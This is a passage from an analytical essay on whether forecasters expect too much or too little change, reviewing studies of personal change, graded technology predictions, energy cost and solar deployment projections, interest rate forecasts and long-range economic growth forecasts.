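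The finding that people expected too much improvement is more secure than the finding that they underpredicted absolute change. Uncertainty about direction and noise in the answers both make absolute change exceed predicted change, even when people forecast as well as anyone could. These could explain a gap as small as 0.15 points on an 11-point scale, but neither is likely to shift a whole group's average in one direction. A shared misfortune could, and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the last two waves, but it would not explain why older people did better than they had expected.

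### Later studies

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, repeated the personality survey with 76 students in Britain and 99 in Macau. On a seven-point scale, the British students remembered an average change of 1.75 points over ten years and expected 1.05. The Chinese students remembered 1.20 and expected 1.17, so they showed no illusion. The two groups differed mainly in what they remembered, not in what they predicted, and the same was true when students rated their values. This fits the suspicion that the gap between remembered and expected change comes partly from memory. But when Guo and Spina asked directly how much the students' values would change, the British students also predicted less change than the Chinese students.

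Guo and Spina attribute the difference to the past feeling closer to Chinese participants, which leaves less time for change to have happened. The students were also about 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about 10, and most people do change more between 10 and 20 than between 20 and 30. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 likewise thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and expected no further rise, which is roughly what research on personality development shows. The original surveys avoided this problem by comparing people's predictions with the changes reported by people ten years older.

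*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, asked 887 Americans to rate how much people in general change, on average, in 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90. It compared the ratings with long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Participants rated extraversion as the most stable characteristic, but in the surveys it fell by about 0.8 standard deviations over the lifespan, a larger change than in most of the other characteristics. For self-esteem, life satisfaction and similar characteristics, participants mostly overestimated change. Because the study put both the ratings and the measured changes on a relative scale, overestimates and underestimates had to balance out. The results therefore show which characteristics people see as too stable relative to the others, but not whether people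 expect too little change overall.

### From oneself to the world

Economists have a related idea called projection bias, which George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin set out in 2003. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far, because they project their present tastes onto the future. In the economists' model, the value a person expects something to have in a future situation is (1 − α) times its true value in that situation plus α times its value now. The person predicts correctly if α is 0 and assumes the value will not change if α is 1.

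Renoult, Kopp and colleagues, in *You'll change more than I will*, tested whether people make this error about others. They asked 134 students, with an average age of 19, about things that young people stereotypically like, such as chart music, and things that old people stereotypically like, such as jazz and bridge. The students rated how much they liked each thing now and would like it at 70, how much a typical person their age would like it now and at 70, and how much someone who is 70 today would like it. They expected their own liking for the youthful things to fall from 4.88 to 3.34 on a seven-point scale, and their typical peer's to fall from 5.56 to 3.31. They rated today's 70-year-olds' liking for those things at 2.57.

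If today's 70-year-olds show what the students will be like, α is about 0.33 for the students themselves and 0.25 for their peers. For jazz and bridge, it is about 0.55 for themselves and 0.30 for their peers. These are rough illustrations, because the benchmark is the students' own idea of old people, and today's students may well still like chart music at 70. The bias was weaker for other people, but it didn't disappear. *Predicting our own and others future preferences* reports that predictions for someone close fall between those for oneself and those for a typical peer. When the original paper appeared, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven told reporters that people don't hold this belief about others at all, according to SciTechDaily's *People Underestimate How Much They'll Change in the Future* (2013). The later results suggest this was too strong.

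The illusion would bias forecasts of technology or politics only if its cause also applied to things other than oneself. Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two possible causes. One is that people think well of themselves and don't like to imagine becoming someone else, which wouldn't lead them to underestimate a fall in battery prices. The other is that people find future changes hard to imagine and mistake this difficulty for a sign that the changes are unlikely. This could affect almost any forecast, since inventions and political upheavals are hard to imagine too. The weaker bias about peers suggests that part of the illusion is personal, and the rest could come from the difficulty of imagining change. These studies asked only about people, so experiments on how people extend trends are a better test.

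Forecasters would also have to rely on their own tastes. Some questions invite this, such as how many households will buy a new device or whether voters will come to accept a law they now dislike. A forecaster who asks "would I want that?" brings projection bias into the answer. Someone who extends a series of past prices has much less opportunity to do so.

Even then, individual errors need not make forecasts about the world wrong, because most forecasts concern totals and averages. In the MIDUS sample, average life satisfaction was 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94 in the three waves, while individuals' ratings moved by about a point between the last two. Even if every participant had underestimated their own change, a forecast of no change for the group would have been almost exactly right. The illusion would matter only if many people's tastes moved in the same direction, as they do when a new technology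 or a social movement spreads.

If people predict the world the way they predict their own lives, their optimism should carry over too. The students Molouki and colleagues followed expected too little decline, and the younger adults in MIDUS expected too much improvement. Forecasters with the same habit would underestimate setbacks and overestimate progress, as the 2022 forecasters did with the price of hydrogen.

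## Scoring old technology forecasts

Amara's law is about technology, so old predictions of new inventions are a natural way to test it. Several people have graded predictions made ten to fifty years earlier. The typical miss was an invention that came late or never came, which means the forecaster expected too much change. But the graders worked from lists of inventions that somebody had named in advance, which leave out most of the cases in which forecasters expected too little.

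### The hundred innovations of 1967

One of the most famous lists is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They named 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded all 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. The best grades were "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay", for a good one that had. The others were "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", the last for predictions that made the grader wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

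The four highest-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, business computers everywhere, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four lowest were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Every item on the list was a change that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000, so every failed item means they expected too much. The size of the error depends on how sure they were. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading,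 because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds allow for probabilities of up to 83%, so the first 100 must have been higher. If so, the signed error was at least 38 percentage points toward too much change. Even if "a great likelihood" meant only 65%, the error would be 20 points.

There are reasons to judge the two authors leniently. They said the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were worded so loosely that the panel could not agree on them. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% was a poor result.

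Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, later went through the list. He had hoped for a better result, because he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts to be about 67% accurate. He judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and that another 25 had come close. Counting those 25 as correct would raise Kahn and Wiener's score from 49% to 74%.

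Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight: infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Albright attributed the difference to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which already existed in 1967 and continued.

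The 80% shows that Kahn and Wiener were mostly right about which computing and communication technologies would arrive. We can infer little from it about whether they foresaw how much these technologies would matter, because Albright's scale had no grade for an innovation that came sooner or went further than they expected. Underprediction would be most plausible in computing, but the scale could not detect it there.

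### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. The three writers were famous for their stories, so they probably didn't become famous because their forecasts came true, although writers whose imagined futures aged badly may have been less likely to stay famous.

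Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb scored the three writers' technology predictions. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. It searched the files for predictions about technology and marked each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

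The table covers predictions with horizons of thirty years or more. Karnofsky left the ambiguous group out of the hit rate, as in the fifth column. The last column counts that group as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, group left out | Hit rate, group counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
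| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers' accuracy differed more on difficult predictions, those rated 4 or 5. Excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Of the 458 predictions, 25 were difficult, dated and purely about what technology could do. Arb marked 11 of these right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous.

Karnofsky called the overall record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine", rating Asimov's impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, the report on Arb's work, was slightly less positive, calling the writers neither great nor terrible.

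Karnofsky's tables do not show whether the wrong predictions overestimated or underestimated progress, but all the ones he quotes overestimated it. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and in 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater, perhaps by the end of the century. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted the end of cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

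Several of the correct predictions were of limited change. Asimov said that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Heinlein said that war would not end and there would be no time travel. As with Kahn and Wiener, the best of the bolder correct predictions were about communication. Asimov predicted that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and Clarke predicted that people would do business from Bali as easily as from London.

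### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

The programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher verdict in the same year. Luu took the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions that were specific enough to check. Many had made too few such predictions for a meaningful score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Part of the disagreement is about how to grade. One of Luu's objections to Arb's scoring is that near misses should count as misses and only truly ambiguous predictions should be left out. Arb put both in the same group, so Luu's rule would produce rates somewhere between the last two columns of the table, lowering the writers' scores by at most nine percentage points.

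Graders must also decide whether to count vague predictions. Arb marked two such passages "unambiguously right". One said that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to its fullest, and the other only asked a series of questions about computers in professional sport. Arb also gave credit for a prediction that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would have left out the first two because nothing could have proved them wrong, and also declined to score predictions that an existing trend would continue. Excluding predictions this easy to get right lowers the success rate, but Luu did not regrade the whole set to measure by how much.

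Graders also differ over how literally to read a prediction. Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Taken literally, 4.5 of the nine came true, but the score rises to seven or eight with credit for getting the direction right. Most of the changes Yegge predicted did happen, though a little later than he expected.

Even the number of predictions in a text depends on the reader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave AI models one of Asimov's newspaper articles and asked them to find and score the predictions. One model found anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, a model gave seven the same score as Arb did, and the models generally graded more harshly.

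Most of the gap between Karnofsky and Luu comes from whose predictions they graded rather than from these choices. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists under stricter rules. The futurists made many bold predictions, often with early deadlines. In 1998, for example, Dixon expected speech recognition to make typing obsolete by 2008 and video phones to be everywhere by 2005. An invention is much less likely to arrive within seven years than within fifty, so the futurists' low scores also fit the first half of Amara's law.

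The two also have different standards for a good record. Karnofsky thinks getting about half of a set of non-obvious predictions right over several decades is impressive, but he admits he has no numerical benchmark. Luu asks whether the futurists' methods produce predictions that anyone should rely on. They mostly agree that the errors were toward predicting too much change. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil "too aggressive overall", and Luu blames the errors on the habit of assuming that exponential growth will continue or speed up.

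### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil expects technology to advance at an accelerating rate, and people have graded his predictions more often than those of most forecasters. According to Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with Kurzweil, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", for a combined accuracy of 86%. Diamandis cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded the entries on that list and found 4 of 59 correct.

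Stuart Armstrong organised two less partisan exercises in which volunteers graded predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999. The first, in 2013, covered predictions about 2009, and the second, in 2020, covered predictions about 2019. Volunteers could grade each prediction "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". According to Karnofsky's summary, true and false grades were about equal for 2009. For 2019, false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all grades were flatly "false".

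Luu objects that these figures come from adding up every vote, even though volunteers could skip any prediction. In the first exercise, eight people graded 172 predictions, but only Armstrong graded them all, and only one other person graded more than half. For the second exercise, Luu averaged the votes on each prediction instead, and the share counted as "true" fell from 12% to about 3% (3 of 105).

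But averaging also moves scores toward the middle of the scale. If six people vote "true" and four vote "weakly false", the average is close to "weakly true", even though most of them thought the prediction had come true. Averaging also lowers the share rated flatly "false", from 52% of the votes to about 30% of the predictions (32 of 105). So Luu's 3% probably understates Kurzweil's record, and the 12% is unreliable for the reason Luu gives. Failures far outnumber successes under both methods.

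The vast majority of failed predictions overestimated how much would change. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual growth at the time at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029. Other predicted inventions arrived late. Kurzweil expected a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, and Luu thinks speech recognition became usable, with major corrections, in about 2013. Many of the predictions that came true were safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse.

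The two exercises suggest that Kurzweil's predictions overshot more at twenty years than at ten, the opposite of what Amara's law implies. But this compares two noisy sets of grades for one unusually optimistic forecaster.

### Military forecasts and dated events

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a much higher success rate. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, they searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and kept five, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, a magazine article and a think-tank report. They rewrote the predictions as 81 plain statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

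Ten senior army scientists graded the 81 statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. By looser measures, 66 statements (81%) were at least half true, and 72 (89%) at least pointed to a field in which researchers had made real progress and were still working. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat the claim of 76% or better and conclude that such forecasts can guide NATO's research spending.

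Scores differed by type of technology, much as Albright found. The 38 statements about gathering, processing and disrupting information scored 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. This makes it less likely that Kahn and Wiener's success with computing was luck, but Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious.

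Part of the high score comes from a generous definition of success. A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete working system, even if no army had adopted it. The rule was meant to allow for armies' tendency to wait for a war before buying new equipment. It is reasonable for judging predictions of what engineers can build, but it ignores the delay in adoption, where the short-run error lies in Greenstein's account of Amara's law. Counting only equipment in regular use would probably have turned some correct forecasts into overpredictions of change.

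Fye and colleagues found a 14% success rate for long forecasts, using a much harder test than Kott and Perconti's. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted in 1990 that a new sensor would exist in 2010, the horizon was 20 years, so the sensor had to appear between 2004 and 2016. A sensor that appeared in 2000 would make the forecast a failure under this rule but a success under Kott and Perconti's.

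Fye and colleagues also examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than others. Bryce Space and Technology, the company behind this research, reported the same advantage from its work for the US Department of Defense.

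Simple extrapolations of technology costs were unbiased up to eleven years ahead, which fits with the advantage of quantitative methods. But Kurzweil and Dixon also extrapolated, and did badly. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines were getting cheaper, but concluded from this that homes would have many of them. A cost trend is not enough to predict what people will do with the cheaper product. Luu adds that by the time Kurzweil was predicting ever faster growth in computing power, engineers widely expected the growth to slow.

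### Inventions nobody named

A grader can mark a prediction on these lists wrong if the invention never arrives, but can't mark a forecaster wrong for missing an invention that did arrive, because the list has no entry for it. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. They note that for an army, failing to predict a weapon is as serious as predicting one that never arrives, since a country could face an enemy that has the unforeseen weapon.

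A forecaster can have the same hit rate whether they expected too much change or too little. Suppose a forecaster lists every invention they expect over the next thirty years, and 45 of the 100 on the list arrive, a hit rate of 45%. If 60 inventions of similar importance arrive in all, the forecaster expected too much change, and the pace ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. If 300 arrive, the forecaster expected far too little, and the ratio is 3.

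Omissions are hard to score because real forecasters rarely give a full account of the future. Kahn and Wiener never said that their 100 innovations were the only ones coming, so leaving something out was not a prediction that it wouldn't happen. Omissions are also easy to find with hindsight. Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide* mocks Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) for missing global warming, holes in the ozone layer and AIDS, and for predicting that by 2000 much of the population would live on the ocean floor or in floating cities. The prediction failed and the omissions are real, but any book about the future leaves out most of what happens.

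The usual grading hides predictions of too little change, even when a forecaster names an invention. In 1998 Dixon predicted that digital cameras would match the quality of film by 2020. They did so long before then, and Luu scored the prediction as correct while noting that Dixon had badly underestimated the pace. Kott and Perconti's rule has the same effect because it accepts anything that arrived "in 2020 or earlier". An invention that arrives fifteen years early counts as a hit, while one that arrives fifteen years late counts as a miss. Luu did mark one of Dixon's predictions wrong for being too low. Dixon had expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast over the internet, each to a few dozen or a few hundred listeners, but far more people did.

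A fairer audit would include both predictions that something will happen and predictions that it won't. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters had expected nine of them to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. If most of the five errors were developments that forecasters had expected not to happen, that would be evidence of underprediction, but Kott and Perconti give only the total. Their own 81 statements include at least two predictions that something would not happen. Both are from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who predicted that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms.

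If forecasts give dates, graders can also measure errors in both directions by recording how early or late each event was. The TechCast project asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its founder, William Halal, reports an average error of +3/−1 years at a ten-year horizon. If the plus sign means that events came later than forecast, the experts more often predicted adoption too early than too late.

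To measure omissions directly, a researcher would need to list important inventions without reference to any forecast, then count how many the forecasters had named. The researcher would also need to report the hit rate, because a forecaster who named every conceivable invention would miss nothing but be wrong most of the time. None of the audits described here measured omissions this way, and Kott and Perconti recommend doing so in future research.

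Without such a count, a correction for underprediction is guesswork, and the futurist Gerard O'Neill's attempt went badly. Writing in the early 1980s, he studied the failures of earlier forecasters more carefully than most. He concluded that they had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technological change. He considered spaceflight one of their biggest misses, so he predicted much more of it. He expected many colonies in space by about 2010, with many new ones under construction every year.

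## Scoring forecasts of costs, interest rates and growth

Numerical forecasts avoid the main weakness of the invention lists, which left out whatever forecasters failed to predict. The signed error in a forecast of the cost of solar power in 2020 shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, and by how much. Energy costs, interest rates and economic growth all have long statistical records, and forecasters in these fields make numerical forecasts.

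### Energy costs

The costs of solar and wind power have fallen for decades, so a forecast that was too high predicted too little change. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues scored forecasts, made up to ten years ahead, of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and the researchers produced the others with statistical models that extend past cost trends. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost. But the models' medians were usually closer to the actual cost, and their ranges contained it much more often.

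Even the trend baseline predicted too little change here, although the earlier test of cost trends found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, one cause affected all six technologies, and five misses out of six are much weaker evidence than they would be if the technologies were independent. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the research centres involved, the senior researcher Diaz Anadon warns that the study covers a particular period and correlated technologies.

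The misses for solar power were much larger. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections from nine teams that model the economy and the climate together. The projections had the cost of solar systems falling by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate, so the pace ratio was about 3.5 on a linear scale and 6 on a logarithmic one.

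The modellers would say that these were projections for exploring climate policy, not forecasts. They also built in assumptions that all limited how much change the models could project. Many models included a floor below which the cost of solar power could not fall, and a limit on how fast the world could install it. Without such limits, the models would have projected implausibly fast construction of solar plants. But actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that floors exist. In 2010, another group forecast 2020 solar costs by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production. Its forecast was far more accurate than any of the modellers' projections.

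The same modellers did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, so a forecast of no change would have done well over the long run. Way and colleagues say the vast majority of technologies are like this. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not declined in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Forecasters who generalised from solar power and expected costs to fall rapidly everywhere would have overpredicted change for most technologies, as the 2022 tournament forecasters did for hydrogen.

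In 2015, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California asked wind experts for a median forecast of wind power's future costs and a low figure that they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. By 2019, costs had already fallen below the low figures, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). The experts also expected the typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030, but the typical US turbine had already reached 2.5 by 2019. That is 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time, or about 1.4 times the expected pace if the experts expected steady growth.

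Extending the long-term trend would have underpredicted the fall in onshore wind costs. Over those five years, costs fell by 35–46% for each doubling of total capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Berkeley Lab speculates that competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates may have contributed. The experts whose 2015 forecasts came closest had predicted lower costs and given wider ranges than the others.

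When the team repeated the survey in 2020, the 140 experts who answered expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half as much as the 2015 experts had predicted. Both groups expected similar percentage reductions from their starting points, so the 2020 forecast was lower mainly because it started from a lower current cost. The expected pace of change may turn out to be right, since nobody yet knows whether the rapid fall in costs during 2014–2019 was exceptional.

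Experts may forecast a technology's cost better if researchers ask them about the technology itself instead of its price. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then used the cost records of similar technologies to turn the ratings into cost ranges. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

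Newer projections are less pessimistic than the old ones, but still high compared with recent costs. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, collects more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies published since 2020. Most of the costs projected for 2050 are close to what builders already pay, and the projected cost of large solar plants in the United States is 30% above the current one. Ryan Wiser describes an older American forecast in NREL's *A Decade of Transformation*. He recalls that he and his colleagues once expected large solar plants to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050, and that the actual cost in 2022 was $1,000. None of these 2050 forecasts can be scored yet, but they can only come true if costs stop falling or rise again.

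### Solar installations

Forecasters have also underestimated growth in the solar capacity that the world installs. Critics usually single out the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Woodwell Climate (2026), a research centre, writes that IEA projections have repeatedly underestimated solar deployment over the past 15 years, and Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports on a new book about the same error.

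Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019, the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to peak at 120–125 gigawatts (GW) through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic. By 2024, yearly additions were around 540 GW, judging by a later IEA scenario that pv magazine describes. That is more than four times the peak Wood Mackenzie expected. BloombergNEF, another research firm, forecast in 2019 that the world would add 124–157 GW in 2021, and later raised this to 160–209 GW.

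Official projections tend to be too low partly because of how agencies define them. Baseline projections usually include only existing policies, as Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* explains, but governments in the United States and elsewhere went on to increase their promotion of renewable energy. A projection that leaves out future policy will be too low when governments add support and too high when they remove it.

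In 2025, the IEA cut its forecast for growth in all renewable power by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook*. Its October forecast for solar additions in 2025 was almost exactly right, but it was an easy forecast with less than three months of the year left. The IEA expected nearly 600 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), and the total was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

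*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA's latest forecast is 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031. That averages 600 GW a year over six years, so the IEA is in effect using the no-change baseline for yearly additions. This kind of forecast failed badly in 2019, but it could do better this time. *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) reports that the consultancy GlobalData expects additions to fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018.

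### Interest rates

Bond analysts look like a clear case of forecasters who stay too close to the present. *The Status Quo Bias of Bond Market Analysts* (Gubaydullina, Hein and Spiwoks, 2011) covers forecasts of ten-year government bond rates in twelve countries between 1989 and 2009. Each forecast was the average of many analysts' answers. Over twelve months, the American rate moved up or down by an average of 0.77 percentage points, while the forecast moves averaged 0.35, a pace ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 2.9 for Britain and about 1.2 for Switzerland, the only country where the forecast moves were nearly as large as the actual ones. Over three months, the forecast American moves were also less than half as large as the actual ones.

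Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that analysts underestimate how far interest rates will move because they are attached to the current rate. But the study measured absolute change, so even sensible analysts would seem too cautious if they couldn't tell which way a rate would move, as in the dispute over life satisfaction. Averaging also shrinks the forecast moves, because forecasts of a rise cancel out forecasts of a fall.

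A better test would check whether, when analysts forecast a rise, rates rose by more than forecast. If they did, the analysts were too cautious. If rates instead fell about half the time, forecasts of even smaller moves would have been more accurate. The sample size also makes the results look more certain than they are, because the 221 one-year forecasts for the United States were made monthly and overlap, so they cover only about eighteen separate years.

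Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, note that for most of the period from 1981 to 2019 forecasters kept overpredicting American short-term interest rates, which mostly fell. They missed a large change, but not because their forecasts stayed too close to the present. Whenever they forecast a rise and rates fell, a forecast of no change would have been closer. One explanation is that they misjudged the normal interest rate and kept expecting rates to return to it.

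### Long-range growth forecasts

Morikawa, in *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*, checked ten-year growth forecasts that 608 economists in Japan, mostly university researchers, gave in surveys in 2006 and 2007. On average, they overestimated yearly growth by 0.5–0.6 percentage points after adjusting for inflation, and by 1.3–1.4 points before. These figures leave out 2008 and 2009, the years of the global financial crisis, because Morikawa had asked the economists to assume no major shocks.

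The Japanese government was further off. In 2006 it forecast that the economy would grow 2.2% a year over 2005–2015, but excluding the crisis years it grew 1.3% a year. Over ten years, growth of 2.2% a year would make the economy 24% larger and growth of 1.3% would make it 14% larger, so the pace ratio is just under 0.6.

Expertise did not help much. Macroeconomists were about 0.2 points more optimistic than other researchers, although academics as a whole were less optimistic than forecasters at private institutes. Morikawa suggests that the respondents may have extended past growth into the future, or that the government's policies turned out worse than they expected. All 608 forecasts concern one country over roughly one decade, so they amount to little more than one observation. However, Morikawa cites studies of official three-year forecasts in which the economist Jeffrey Frankel and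 a colleague found that optimism tends to increase with the horizon.

### Revising too little, then too much

Halperin and Mazlish provide the broadest evidence on economic forecasts. They used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, dating as far back as 1989, on economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment. The forecasts cover the current year through five years ahead, plus an average for years six to ten. They had only the average forecast for each country, and excluded outcomes from 2020 onward because of COVID-19.

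Halperin and Mazlish looked for two kinds of error. Forecasters under-revise if, after they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still, and over-revise if it tends to be lower than the new forecast. Their forecasts are too extreme if unusually high ones tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. In the table, the second column is positive where forecasters revised too little and negative where they revised too much. The third column is negative where forecasts were too extreme. The last column shows how much of the squared error Halperin and Mazlish removed by correcting for both kinds of error.

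| Years ahead | Revision | Extremity | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current year) | 0.16 | −0.06 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 16% |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 16% |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 16% |
| 6–10 | −0.21 | −0.44 | 22% |

The −0.21 in the bottom row means that when forecasters raised a forecast for six to ten years ahead by one standard deviation, the new forecast was on average 0.21 standard deviations too high. Forecasters clearly revised too little only for the current year, and the figure for one year ahead is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For two or more years ahead they revised too much, and the error was larger for forecasts further ahead.

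A general bias toward the status quo would produce the opposite pattern. Forecasters would revise too little when news arrived, so the second column would be positive in every row. If the bias grew with the horizon, as the second half of Amara's law suggests, the largest number would be at the bottom. Unusual forecasts would also be too mild, so the third column would be positive. But for forecasts two or more years ahead, Halperin and Mazlish's correction moves unusual forecasts back toward their normal level.

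This is consistent with some versions of the idea that people expect the future to resemble the present. Suppose a country's economy normally grows by 3% a year, and a boom lifts growth to 6%. Forecasters raise their long-range growth forecast from 3% to 4%, and growth then returns to 3%. They revised too much because they expected some of the boom to last, so they overpredicted the size of the future economy and underpredicted the fall in the growth rate. Halperin and Mazlish say their results fit a model in which people read too much into current data when judging the long-run average. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, likewise found that American forecasters often revise their long-range forecasts, and tend to do so when their short-range forecasts change.

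The pattern holds separately for rich countries and emerging economies, and for the earlier and later halves of the data. It also holds without the forecasts whose horizons spanned the 2008 crisis. Forecasters did not disagree more about the distant future than the near future, which makes it less likely that they only seem to over-revise because of random noise in their long-range forecasts.

Halperin and Mazlish measured each forecast against earlier ones for the same country, variable and horizon, so their method cannot detect a constant bias. It would miss the error if every forecast for Japan was half a point too high, as Morikawa's results suggest. The last column may also overstate the gains at long horizons, because the correction appears to use all earlier surveys, including some whose outcomes nobody could have known when the next forecast was made.

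### Ranges that are too narrow

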